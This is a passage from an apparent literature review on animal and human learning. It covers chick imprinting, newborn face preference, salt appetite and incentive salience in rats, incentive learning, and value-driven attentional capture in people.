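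Later results are less consistent. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed inexperienced chicks two point-light hens that stood either face to face or back to back. Females preferred the facing pair, but males had no preference, which the researchers attribute to males' low social motivation. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (2023) tested whether chicks prefer an object that keeps the same end in front as it moves. They did not, and females preferred one that did not keep the same end in front. It is also unclear how many of these attractions lead to attachment, because a chick that approaches a small moving object may be looking for its mother or for food.

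### Face preference in human newborns

The work on chicks inspired a similar theory about babies. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed that infants are born with some information about the structure of faces. This information, called Conspec, guides newborns to look at face-like patterns. A separate system, Conlern, learns what particular people look like, but does not influence where babies look until they are about two months old.

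Newborns prefer face-like images in many experiments, but the preference does not grow steadily with age. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* (2017) compares studies that used still pictures and finds that most report no preference for faces between one and three months. The preference becomes consistent only after about three and a half months. The gap could mark a change from one system to another, as the two-process theory predicts. It could also reflect the difficulty of testing very young babies, whose alertness varies a lot.

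Newborns also did not look significantly more at upright face-like patterns than at inverted ones when researchers reversed light and dark in the pictures. Perhaps they need to see dark eyes in a lighter face. But *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) warns that the reversal might make any pattern harder to distinguish from its background, so the result does not reveal much about faces in particular.

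The most serious difficulty is that babies usually see people before they see an experimenter's pictures. Nelson (2001) favours the explanation that frequent exposure to faces shapes the brain from the first minutes of life. Researchers have tested babies within half an hour of birth, which leaves little time for such learning but does not rule it out. Chicks raised in the dark have never seen a face, so Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) tested newly hatched chicks as well as human newborns in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. The chicks show that a brain can develop a preference for faces without seeing any. Human brains plausibly do the same, but the evidence from babies is weaker.

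Recent work on older infants gives further reason for caution about single tests. *Infants' Visual Preference for Upright Faces During the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* (2025) measured how long babies looked at upright and inverted faces. Among the four- to five-month-olds, one baby spent 34% of its looking time on the upright unmasked faces and another spent 80%. *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures* (2026) reports that different measures of infants' interest in people, including their preference for faces over objects, do not agree. A baby's score on one of these tests may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly people attract its attention in general.

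### Lehrman's objection

Even the clear results from chicks raise the question of what "innate" means. Lorenz held that instinctive behaviour was rigid and that experience did not modify it as the animal grew up. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this idea in "A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior". He objected to the assumption that a behaviour could develop independently of the individual's experience.

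The usual evidence for an instinct was that an animal raised in isolation still showed it. But an isolated animal still moves, feels its own body and hears its own voice, and any of these experiences might contribute to the behaviour. Calling the behaviour innate can discourage people from finding out how it develops. *Comparative Psychology*, an older review of the field, describes "innate" as a label that "merely sets a problem", applied to whatever an animal seems to have had no chance to learn.

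The dark-reared chicks could not see a hen, but the researchers still handled them and put them in a wheel, and without such stimulation the preference for hens did not appear. Bolhuis concludes that dividing the causes of development into innate and experiential ones is misleading. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* notes that Lorenz never gave up a strong division between the innate and the learned.

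### Ducklings that hear themselves before hatching

The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb looked for the kind of hidden experience Lehrman had in mind. A mallard hen calls her ducklings out of the nest, and newly hatched ducklings prefer her species' call to those of other birds, even if they have never heard it. When Gottlieb briefly exposed ducklings to a model that gave a wood duck's call, they came to prefer that call to a chicken's, but they still preferred the mallard call to both. Even prolonged exposure to the wood duck's call only led them to like it as much as the mallard's.

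The bias begins inside the egg. Twelve to 24 hours before hatching, mallard embryos incubated with other eggs clapped their bills more when they heard the mallard call, but not when they heard a wood duck, a chicken or other ducklings. Embryos incubated in isolation did not yet distinguish between the calls, although they preferred the mallard call a day after hatching.

*Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks* (2025) summarises earlier work by Gottlieb and colleagues, who recorded at least three kinds of call from duck embryos and found that almost all the embryos could produce several notes by day 24. Gottlieb isolated embryos and also temporarily silenced them, because an isolated embryo can still hear itself. Bolhuis reports that the preference for the mallard call first developed without any experience of sound, but became less specific when the embryos could hear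 neither themselves nor their siblings. To keep the preference after hatching, they had to hear an embryonic call at four notes per second during a particular period, and the same call at other speeds did not work.

*Developmental and dynamic systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that silencing the embryos eliminated the preference, and adds that silenced embryos exposed to a chicken's call later preferred that call. Bolhuis's more detailed account suggests that the embryos' own calls maintain and sharpen a preference that has already begun to form. On either account, a duckling's liking for a call it has never heard depends partly on other sounds. *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens* (2024) notes that sounds heard in the egg can also change how birds later respond to different kinds of call.

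*Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* reports that, in experiments under simulated natural conditions, ducklings did not seem to imprint on the hen's appearance until after they had left the nest. If so, they first follow the hen because of her call, and following her lets them learn what she looks like.

### Unlearned but dependent on experience

Neither the chick's attraction to heads nor the duckling's attraction to its mother's call is innate if "innate" means developing independently of all experience. Lehrman's criticism does not rule out a narrower meaning, that the animal did not acquire the preference by learning about its object. The chicks' preference fits this meaning well, because an hour in a dark running wheel gives them no information about what a head looks like.

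The ducklings' preference is harder to classify because it begins before they hear anything, but they need to hear calls with a particular rhythm to maintain it. If their mother's call has a similar rhythm, they have learned something about her voice from hearing their own. Researchers therefore have to specify which experiences they ruled out before calling a preference innate in the narrower sense. For example, a chick can prefer a head and neck without ever having seen one, but it may need to be handled before the preference appears.

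## Salt-starved rats that want a cue they had learned to avoid

Some innate preferences appear only in certain conditions. A chick needs some handling before it prefers a hen, and a rat needs to be short of sodium before it likes very salty water. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (Chang and Smith, 2018) traces the discovery of this salt appetite to Curt Richter, who removed the adrenal glands of rats in 1936. Without these glands, the rats lost sodium and immediately began to drink more of a weak salt solution than of water.

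Laboratory rats get enough sodium in their food that they have normally never had a serious shortage. Researchers can therefore teach a rat that a cue comes before a disgusting salty taste, then cause its first sodium shortage and see whether it still avoids the cue.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used 12 rats and three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. Pressing the levers had no effect. After one lever appeared, with its own sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. This solution is about three times as salty as seawater, and rats will not usually drink it by choice. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by a 17% sugar solution. Nothing followed the third lever.

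After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the signals the brain receives when the body lacks sodium. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. They counted how often each rat approached, sniffed or nibbled a lever, and subtracted the number of times it avoided the lever.

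The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, even though they had only ever found the strong salt solution disgusting. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling the lever, and they pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day.

The change was specific to the salt lever. The rats liked the sugar lever as much as before, and still almost never approached the third lever, which predicted nothing. So the injections had not just made them more active or fonder of levers in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a piece of metal as attractive, but this would not explain why they ignored the third lever.

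Later the same day, the salt solution followed the lever again. The rats now showed far more signs of pleasure at the taste than on any previous day, but they were no more attracted to the lever than before. This is further evidence that they had not needed to taste the salt first to want the lever. That night they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml normally.

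Five days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium, the salt lever attracted them much less. They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test, but they had been free to drink weaker salt water while they recovered, so they may have learned something about salt's fading appeal. Their first approach to the lever is stronger evidence, because they had had no such opportunity to learn beforehand.

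### Why a stored value cannot explain the change

The temporal-difference equation changes the value of a cue only after the learner meets the cue and finds out what follows. Suppose the salty taste counts as a reward of −1 and the step size, α, is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the value of the lever is about −0.995. The rat does not see the lever again until the test, so the lever's value is still −0.995 then.

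Each time the lever appears without salt during the test, its value moves towards zero, reaching about −0.35 after ten presentations. An agent with this value would avoid the lever less and less, but would never have a reason to approach it.

Including the state of the body in the situation, s, does not solve the problem. A rat that saw the salt lever while short of sodium would then be in a new situation. That situation's value would start at zero, or at a negative number carried over from the similar situation the rat already knows.

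The rat must have remembered that the lever came before a salty taste, not just that the lever was bad. Its brain must then have evaluated that taste according to what the body currently needed. The rat learned the connection between lever and salt, but the rule that salt is good when the body lacks sodium appears to be innate.

The rats may instead have learned the rule earlier in life. If they were sometimes slightly short of sodium and their food tasted slightly salty, they could have generalised from those meals to a much stronger taste. This seems a lot to learn from small fluctuations in an ordinary diet, but the experiment does not rule it out.

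### "Wanting" and "liking"

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with the theory of incentive salience, the pull that makes a cue or reward hard to ignore and worth approaching. The theory's supporters call this pull "wanting" and the pleasure of the reward itself "liking". In rats, they measure wanting by how eagerly an animal approaches and nibbles, and liking by its facial and mouth movements, much as other researchers judged newborn babies' response to sugar. A rat that likes a taste sticks out its tongue sideways or licks its paws, and one that dislikes it gapes and shakes its head.

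According to the theory, the brain works out how much to want a cue each time it meets one, by combining what it has learned with the current state of the body. In simplified notation, the model that Robinson and Berridge use is:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) is the incentive salience of the cue, and r is what the animal has learned to expect from it. The last term is the discounted value of what comes later, as in the temporal-difference equation. κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If salt shortage raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3. A lever with a learned value of −1 and nothing to follow would then have an incentive salience of about +2, without any new learning. These numbers are invented, but they show why the model adds log κ instead of multiplying the learned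 value by κ, which would make the lever even more repulsive during a salt shortage.

The equation does not explain how the rat knows which lever signals salt. The rat has to know this because κ must apply to salt cues in particular. If κ were a general setting for the whole brain, it would have made the other two levers more attractive as well. Robinson and Berridge recognise that the rat needs this knowledge, and say the calculation draws on a memory of the salty sensation.

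Liking changed along with wanting in this experiment, so it does not show that the two are separate processes. Over 80% of the depleted rats made the movements associated with a pleasant taste near the end of the salt lever's appearance, before any salt had reached their mouths. Berridge and Robinson had already argued for separating wanting from liking in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). They reviewed the evidence and concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them, but may be responsible for their incentive salience. This conflicts with Schultz's view of dopamine as a signal of prediction errors. The salt experiment does not settle that dispute, since the brain could use prediction errors to learn about a cue and still adjust how strongly the cue attracts the animal according to the body's needs.

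Robinson and Berridge also apply their result to addiction. They argue that if a change in brain state can make an animal want a cue for something disgusting, it could produce far stronger cravings when the cue already signals something pleasant, such as a drug. This is plausible, but the experiment did not involve drugs.

### Activity in the brain

To find out which parts of the brain were involved, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active, in another 21 rats. Some saw the salt lever while short of sodium. Others saw no lever while short of sodium, tasted salt while short of sodium, or had normal sodium levels.

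Fos increased most in rats that saw the lever while depleted of salt. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, it was 1,700% higher than in the normal rats. It was more than 600% higher in part of the ventral pallidum, which is closely connected to the nucleus accumbens, and more than 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Salt depletion alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions.

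These percentages are imprecise because each condition had only about five rats. The paper's summary lists the orbitofrontal cortex among the regions with raised activity, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). The paper also doesn't describe a group that saw the salt lever while their sodium levels were normal. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the activity came from combining the lever with the sodium shortage, and how much came from seeing a lever the rats had learned about.

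Fos also cannot show whether a region caused the behaviour. Chang and Smith describe more direct evidence from rats that learned that one compartment of a box contained salt water and another contained sugar water. After a diuretic and two days on a sodium-free diet, the rats explored the box with no salt or sugar in it. They spent more time in the salt compartment than they had before, so a place can become attractive in the same way as a lever. When the researchers used light to switch off neurons in the ventral pallidum, the rats were worse at seeking out the salt compartment but still drank salt water when they could get it. The ventral pallidum therefore seems to matter more for attraction to a place associated with salt than for enjoying or drinking the salt.

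### Rats that have to taste a reward again

Rats do not always adjust so quickly. In many experiments, Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues taught rats to press levers for food or drink, then changed how hungry or thirsty they were. The rats often went on pressing as if nothing had changed, unless they had already eaten or drunk the reward in the new state. The researchers use the term "incentive learning" for finding out how much something is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

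In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) studied 32 rats. The reward was a lemon-flavoured starch solution for half of them and a slightly bitter sugar solution for the rest. For six days the rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half the rats drank their solution only on the thirsty days, and the other half only on the days with free water.

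All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. After the last training session, half of each group got unlimited water and the other half stayed thirsty. The next day, the rats could press the lever for 30 minutes but received no solution, so they could not learn its new value during the test.

| State when the rat first drank the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
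|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The last two rows matter most, since neither group was thirsty during the test. Rats that had only ever drunk the solution while thirsty kept pressing at full speed, while those that had drunk it when they were not thirsty pressed far less. Only the latter group, at 40%, differed significantly from the other three, so the 107% figure is not good evidence that having plenty of water made rats press more.

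When the lever delivered the solution again, the rats that were not thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their performance in training. The solution was worth less to them, but some of them learned this only by drinking it.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether a rat presses less because it knows what the lever produces or because the whole chamber has become less exciting. They taught 24 other rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Each rat had previously drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they had plenty of water, the rats performed less of the action that had produced the solution they had drunk while not thirsty. Since both actions took place in the same chamber, the rats must have connected each action with its own result.

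The effect also works in the other direction. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that were not thirsty to press a lever for a solution, then made them thirsty. Only rats that had already drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. The rats kept avoiding it in a cold room, where its warmth should have been welcome, until they had experienced the lamp there.

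However, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the size of the effect depended on how long the rats had practised pressing. Long practice may turn pressing into a habit that rats repeat with little regard for what it produces.

### A cue compared with a deliberate action

The salt lever was a signal, whereas rats in the incentive-learning experiments had to operate the levers. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) propose that needs such as hunger and thirst influence actions through two processes. One depends on cues that the animal associates with the reward, and the other on the value it has learned to give the result of its action. On this account, a change in the body can immediately alter how strongly a cue attracts the animal, but an animal deciding whether to press a lever relies on a remembered value that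 may be out of date. Robinson and Berridge explain the difference similarly.

Some evidence suggests that the two processes differ in the brain. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from increasing either approach or lever-pressing. They distinguish this effect from incentive learning, which they describe as depending on dopamine differently.

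Another possibility is that evolution may have given rats a rule for salt that they do not have for sugar solutions or food pellets, because a severe lack of sodium can kill. But rats still seem to need incentive learning for salt. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, some rats pressed a lever for salt water while plain water arrived free, and others pressed for plain water while salt water arrived free. When the rats became short of sodium, both groups pressed more, and equally often. If they had been choosing the action for its result, the rats whose lever had produced salt should have pressed more than the others. The memory of salt in the chamber seems to have excited both groups in general.

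Cues for ordinary food and drink can also become more or less attractive as soon as an animal's needs change. Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe an experiment in which rats preferred a place associated with food when hungry and one associated with fluid when thirsty, even if they had never consumed that reward in that state. This result and the 1983 experiment make it unlikely that the difference between salt and other rewards explains the conflict.

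The distinction between cues and actions does not fit the evidence perfectly either. In Balleine's experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. A change in hunger affected pushing immediately but affected pressing only after the rats had eaten the food in the new state. Pushing a flap is as much an action as pressing a lever. When the researchers removed the flap, so that pressing became the last step before the food, a change in hunger affected pressing immediately too.

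In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) directly tested whether the order of actions matters. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sugar water, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse. Right after a session with sugar, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later. The next day, the rats injected right after the session performed less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. Balleine and his colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they reduced rats' hunger by letting them eat their fill, rather than making them ill.

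Balleine and colleagues suggest that cues control the action closest to the reward, while the remembered value controls earlier actions. Their account keeps the two processes, but it means we can no longer tell which one is at work from the kind of behaviour.

### Steven Byrnes's proposal

To explain why the distance from the reward matters, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the neuroscience of motivation, proposes that the learning parts of the brain make two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how good a thought or plan is, based on how similar ones turned out. The second consists of many narrower predictions about the body, such as that a salty taste is about to arrive.

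Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these bodily predictions and compare them with what the body needs. When the salt lever appears, the rat predicts a salty taste whether or not it is short of sodium. The circuits assign this prediction a negative value in a normal rat and a positive value in a depleted one. The rat can therefore switch immediately from avoiding the lever to approaching it, even though its prediction has not changed.

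Byrnes suggests that bodily predictions fade quickly when a delay, a distraction or another step comes before the reward, whereas the general estimate extends much further back from the reward. The salt lever was present for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiments, the rats had to press a lever, go to the dispenser and open a flap. When a rat pressed the lever, its innate circuits would receive little signal that a drink was coming, so it would have to rely on the general estimate, which changes only with experience.

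He illustrates this with a story about Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes has since said that his original account was too simple, because some bodily reactions, at least in people, can begin well in advance.

The proposal fits the flap experiments better than a strict division between cues and actions does. It also explains why only the salt lever became attractive, which κ alone does not explain in Robinson and Berridge's model. But it is flexible enough to fit many results, because Byrnes also allows that some bodily predictions may reach further back than others. It needs tests in which only the delay changes.

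### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Researchers could repeat the salt lever experiment with a gap of several seconds between the lever's withdrawal and the salt. If bodily predictions fade quickly, the lever should lose much of its sudden attraction for rats newly short of sodium. If all that matters is that the lever is a cue, the gap should make little difference, provided the rats learned the connection equally well with and without it.

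In the opposite test, an action would deliver salt straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat would not have to walk to a dispenser. Byrnes's proposal predicts that rats should perform the action more as soon as they need salt, while a strict division between cues and actions predicts that they would first have to taste it. A rod that produces salt when pushed left and sugar when pushed right would work better than a lever. A rat attracted to a lever as a cue might gnaw it and press it by accident, but attraction to the rod would not make a rat push it in one direction more than the other.

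The rats' past experience also matters. Lopez and Paredes-Olay discuss an experiment in which rats pressed more for a weak sugar solution when thirsty, even though they had never tried it while thirsty. They suggest this happened because the solution tasted enough like water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty. To test whether something similar happened with salt, researchers could closely control rats' sodium intake from birth and give only some of them salty food during a mild shortage. If the others still approached the salt lever the first time they were depleted of sodium, the case for an innate rule would be much stronger.

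## Rewarded colours that keep drawing human attention

The salt lever attracted rats because a sodium shortage had changed the value of a salty taste to them. A cue can also keep drawing attention after its reward has stopped, even when noticing it is only a hindrance. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may still notice every cigarette in the room. But nicotine is a powerful drug, so it is hard to tell from smokers how much of this effect comes from ordinary learning. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) studied the effect using coloured circles and rewards of a few cents each.

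### Earning money from red and green circles

In the first experiment, 26 people looked at rings of six coloured circles. One circle in each ring was red or green, and they had to find it and press a key to report whether the line inside was vertical or horizontal. They could therefore use the colour to find the circle, but not to choose the key.

For one of the two colours, 80% of correct answers earned 5¢ and the rest earned 1¢, an average of 4.2¢. For the other colour, 80% earned 1¢ and the rest earned 5¢, an average of 1.8¢. Red was the more valuable colour for half the people and green for the other half. Nobody told them about the difference, and they had 1,008 trials to learn it.

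The participants then did 480 unpaid trials. They now had to find the odd shape, either a circle among diamonds or a diamond among circles, and report the line inside it. The researchers told them to ignore colour. The odd shape was never red or green, but on half of the trials one of the other shapes was red or green.

A later experiment used only 240 training trials and 240 test trials, and doubled the payments to 10¢ and 2¢. Some participants came back 4 to 21 days later and repeated the test without more training.

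| Training | Response time, neither colour present | Low-value colour present | High-value colour present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials (26 people) | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 240 trials (24 people) | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| 240 trials, tested again days later (19 people) | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The high-value colour slowed people by 15 or 16 milliseconds each time, a little over 2% of their response time. It did not increase their errors.

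The delay seems to come from attention moving to the coloured shape rather than from a general hesitation. People are usually slow to return their attention to a place it has just left. In the shorter experiment, participants took 66 ms longer to respond when the odd shape appeared where the high-value colour had been on the previous trial than when it appeared elsewhere. Red and green were also no more eye-catching than the other colours for eight people who did the test without training.

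Surprisingly, the effect lasted for days. In the shorter experiment, each colour appeared without pay on 60 test trials. By the temporal-difference equation with a step size of 0.1, a colour would lose a tenth of its remaining value each time, leaving less than 0.2% by the end. Yet the slowing was just as large when people returned. Perhaps this kind of attention changes more slowly than the equation implies. People may also have treated the search for shapes as a new situation, and so never unlearned the value the colours had in the old one.

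Anderson and Yantis later found some slowing as long as nine months after training, but the effect can fade sooner. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), physically conspicuous distractors slowed people more if they had earned a large reward than if they had earned a small one, but this difference faded over several hundred trials. *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task dependent* describes five experiments that tested people a week after learning, and concludes that the persistence of the effect depends on the task.

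### Is it value or the habit of searching?

By the end of training, people had spent a thousand trials searching for red and green. They might have kept noticing those colours out of habit, regardless of the reward. Psychologists had known since the 1970s that a letter can keep capturing people's attention after they have searched for it for a very long time.

To test this, Anderson and colleagues paid ten new people a flat $25 to complete the same 1,008 training trials, with no payment shown after each answer. Former target colours did not slow these people in the later test, but ten people are too few to rule out a small effect of habit. Comparing the two paid colours would be more convincing, since people had searched for both equally often, but the original paper did not report whether their effects differed significantly.

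In 2016, Sha and Jiang found that former target colours slowed people just as much after unpaid training as after paid training, and that high-value colours were no more distracting than low-value ones. The rewards may have been too small to matter, since participants earned only $2 to $4, compared with about $13 in the short version of the original experiment. The 768 unpaid training trials might also have built a stronger habit, but this explanation is less persuasive because Anderson's ten participants had even more unpaid practice and showed no slowing.

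A larger replication then supported the original claim. Forty people trained with payment took 688 ms to respond when neither colour was present, 689 ms with the low-value colour and 698 ms with the high-value one. Another forty, trained without payment, took 674 ms without a former target colour and 673 ms with one. A reanalysis of the 2011 data also found that the high-value colour had slowed people significantly more than the low-value one (p = 0.034). Value therefore seems to matter, but the difference is so small that an experiment with 40 people has only about a 55% chance of detecting it. We should therefore expect many failed replications even if the effect is real.

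Another way to exclude habit is to make sure that people never search for the rewarded colour. Mike Le Pelley and his colleagues did this in *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention*. From the beginning, people searched for the odd shape out, while the colour of another shape signalled how much a fast, correct answer would earn. The colour still captured attention, and it drew people's eyes even when looking at it cancelled the reward.

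People in this design might still look at the colour deliberately to find out what is at stake. To address this, Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2024), in *On the reliability of value-modulated attentional capture*, rewarded 182 students in an online task and then told them that no more points were available. In the rewarded phase, a high-value colour multiplied the points for an answer by ten. Responses took 713 ms with the high-value colour present, 699 ms with the low-value colour and 665 ms with no coloured shape. During the next 288 trials, without points, the high-value colour still slowed people by about 1.8% relative to the low-value one, compared with 2.1% before. This gap did not shrink significantly over the unrewarded trials.

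*Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* reports that high-value colours later slowed search even when people had not needed to shift attention to them during learning. This resembles the classical conditioning of the sweet wrapper.

In *Reward-Driven Distraction*, Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues combined results from many kinds of experiment. According to *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, they estimated the average effect at 0.35 standard deviations. That is small to medium by the usual conventions of psychology. The effect is less consistent in tasks that involve more thinking. In *Reward-associated distractors can harm cognitive performance*, people did mental addition while distractors appeared. Distractors associated with high reward harmed performance in the first experiment, but in the second their effect depended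 on when they appeared. Offering people money for correct sums improved their accuracy without making them less distractible.

*Distraction driven by reward history* found a distinct form of attentional capture that occurred only when the distractor on the previous trial had been unrewarded. The results were similar whether the reward was money or a contribution to environmental sustainability, and people's attitudes to environmental issues made no difference.

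### Differences between people

Some researchers see value-driven capture as a human form of incentive salience, the pull that made the salt lever attractive to rats, and hope to use it to study addiction. In both paid experiments in 2011, the high-value colour slowed people more if they could hold fewer coloured squares in visual working memory, with a correlation of −0.47. Impulsive people were also more distractible in the first experiment, but not in the shorter second one.

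These correlations call for caution, because a person's response-time score is a poor predictor of their score next time. Garre-Frutos and colleagues cite a study in which people repeated Anderson's test after a week. The correlation between their two sets of response-time scores was only 0.12, and for Le Pelley's version of the task it was 0.09. If a score's reliability is 0.12, its correlation with even a perfect measure of something else should not exceed about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. The correlation of −0.47 is stronger than that, so it may be partly luck in samples of 24 and 26 people. However, the scores could be more consistent within a day than from week to week. Eye-movement scores seem much more reliable, with a correlation of 0.80 over the same week.

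### Two rules for what deserves attention

These experiments show that reward can change attention, but they don't explain what the brain should attend to to learn well. Two theories of animal learning give nearly opposite answers. In 1975, the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals pay more attention to a cue if it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less if it does not. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals attend to a cue when its recent outcomes have surprised them, because they have little left to learn about a cue once they know exactly what follows it.

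Suppose two rats sit in chambers where a fan hums on every trial and food arrives on half of the trials. The first rat hears a tone on exactly the trials with food. The second hears a tone on a random half of the trials, so the tone doesn't predict food. Food counts as a reward of 1.

In Mackintosh's theory, the rat judges each cue separately. After long training, the first rat's tone has a value of 1 and the hum a value of 0.5. When food arrives, the tone's prediction is exact and the hum's is off by 0.5, so attention to the tone rises. For the second rat, the tone and the hum both have a value of 0.5 and are equally wrong every time. Because the tone predicts food no better than the hum does, attention to it falls.

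Pearce and Hall use the size of the error in the rat's overall prediction. In the simplest version of their rule, the attention a cue receives next time equals the size of this error. The first rat predicts food perfectly, so its error is 0 and its attention to the tone falls to 0. The second rat always expects 0.5 and gets either 0 or 1, so the size of its error, and its attention to the tone, stay at 0.5.

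| | Tone that always signals food | Tone that occurs at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mackintosh | Attention rises | Attention falls |
| Pearce and Hall | Attention falls to 0 | Attention stays at 0.5 |

Evidence for Mackintosh's rule comes from experiments that change which type of feature predicts reward. An animal might learn that colour signals food and shape does not, and then face a new problem with unfamiliar colours and shapes. Rats, monkeys and people usually solve the new problem faster if colour matters again than if shape does. They had not yet learned the value of the new colours, so they seem to have learned to attend to colour in general.

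Hall and Pearce had found evidence for their view in 1979. Rats that had often heard a tone before a weak shock were slower than rats new to the tone to learn that it now came before a strong shock. The tone had perfectly predicted the weak shock, so by Mackintosh's rule they should have learned about it quickly. Rats learned faster when the researchers surprised them by leaving out the weak shock a few times before introducing the strong one. In a later experiment by Pearce and Helen Kaye, rats kept turning towards a light for longer if food followed it unpredictably than if food always followed it.

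Both rules may be partly right, because a good predictor helps in deciding what to do now, while an uncertain cue is worth studying for later. In 2015, Tom Beesley and his colleagues tracked people's eyes as they learned and found both patterns in the same experiment. People looked longer at cues when outcomes were uncertain, but among the cues in front of them, they also favoured the better predictor.

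Neither rule explains why the high-value colour distracted people more than the low-value one in Anderson's experiment. The high-value colour paid 0.8¢ more than its average on four correct answers in five, and 3.2¢ less on the fifth. The low-value colour did the reverse. The average surprise was therefore 1.28¢ for both colours, and they predicted payment equally well. The amount of reward a cue predicts, which both rules leave out, seems to attract attention as well.

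How strongly a previously rewarded colour captures attention also depends on how reliable the information about the target's colour was. *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture* varied this reliability between two pairs of former target colours whose rewards had the same average and variability. The pairs captured attention to different degrees. Depending on the version of the task, the difference in capture between high-value and low-value colours could disappear.

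### Learning which features matter

People outside the laboratory rarely know in advance which features to learn about. A diner who enjoys a meal could credit the restaurant, the sauce or the companions. Yael Niv, Yuan Chang Leong and their colleagues studied this problem in an experiment published in 2017. People repeatedly chose between three objects, each of which combined a face, a landmark and a tool. In each round, only one type of feature mattered. For example, choosing an object with a particular tool might earn a reward 75% of the time, and choosing any other object 25% of the time, whatever their faces and landmarks. People had to discover which feature mattered by trial and error.

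The researchers estimated attention from where people looked and from brain scans that showed whether they were processing faces, landmarks or tools. They then compared several learning models. In the model that best predicted people's choices, attention affected both the choice and the learning that followed. This model gives each face, landmark and tool its own value. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, each weighted by attention. After the outcome, the prediction error changes each feature's value in proportion to the attention that feature received.

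Suppose someone gives 80% of their attention to faces and 10% each to landmarks and tools. With a step size of 0.5 and a prediction error of 1, the value of the chosen face rises by 0.4 and that of the chosen tool by only 0.05. If the tool caused the reward, this person has learned mostly about features that did not matter. Someone who divided their attention equally would have raised all three values by about 0.17, learning more about the tool but just as much about each of the two irrelevant features.

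Learning also tended to shift people's attention towards the type of feature in which they had found a highly valued example. This can make learning efficient once they are attending to the relevant type of feature, but a few lucky rewards for one face could also keep someone focused on faces for several trials. Unlike the newly hatched chick's attraction to heads, this focus depends on recent rewards. The experiment cannot fully separate cause from effect, because the researchers measured attention without controlling it. Still, the model successfully predicted choices from measured attention, which makes it unlikely that attention merely accompanied the learning.

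### Planning with only some of the objects

Attention also limits planning. In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues proposed the theory of value-guided construal, which holds that people plan with a simplified picture of a situation, or construal, that leaves out objects that would not improve the plan. In their experiments, people finding their way through simple mazes reported being more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, their construals should include.

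Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write the theory as:

VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) + Cost(C)

VOR is the value of using construal C in situation s. The first term on the right is the reward the person can actually expect from π_C, a plan based only on the objects in C. The second term is the penalty for mental effort, which is −1 for each object in C.

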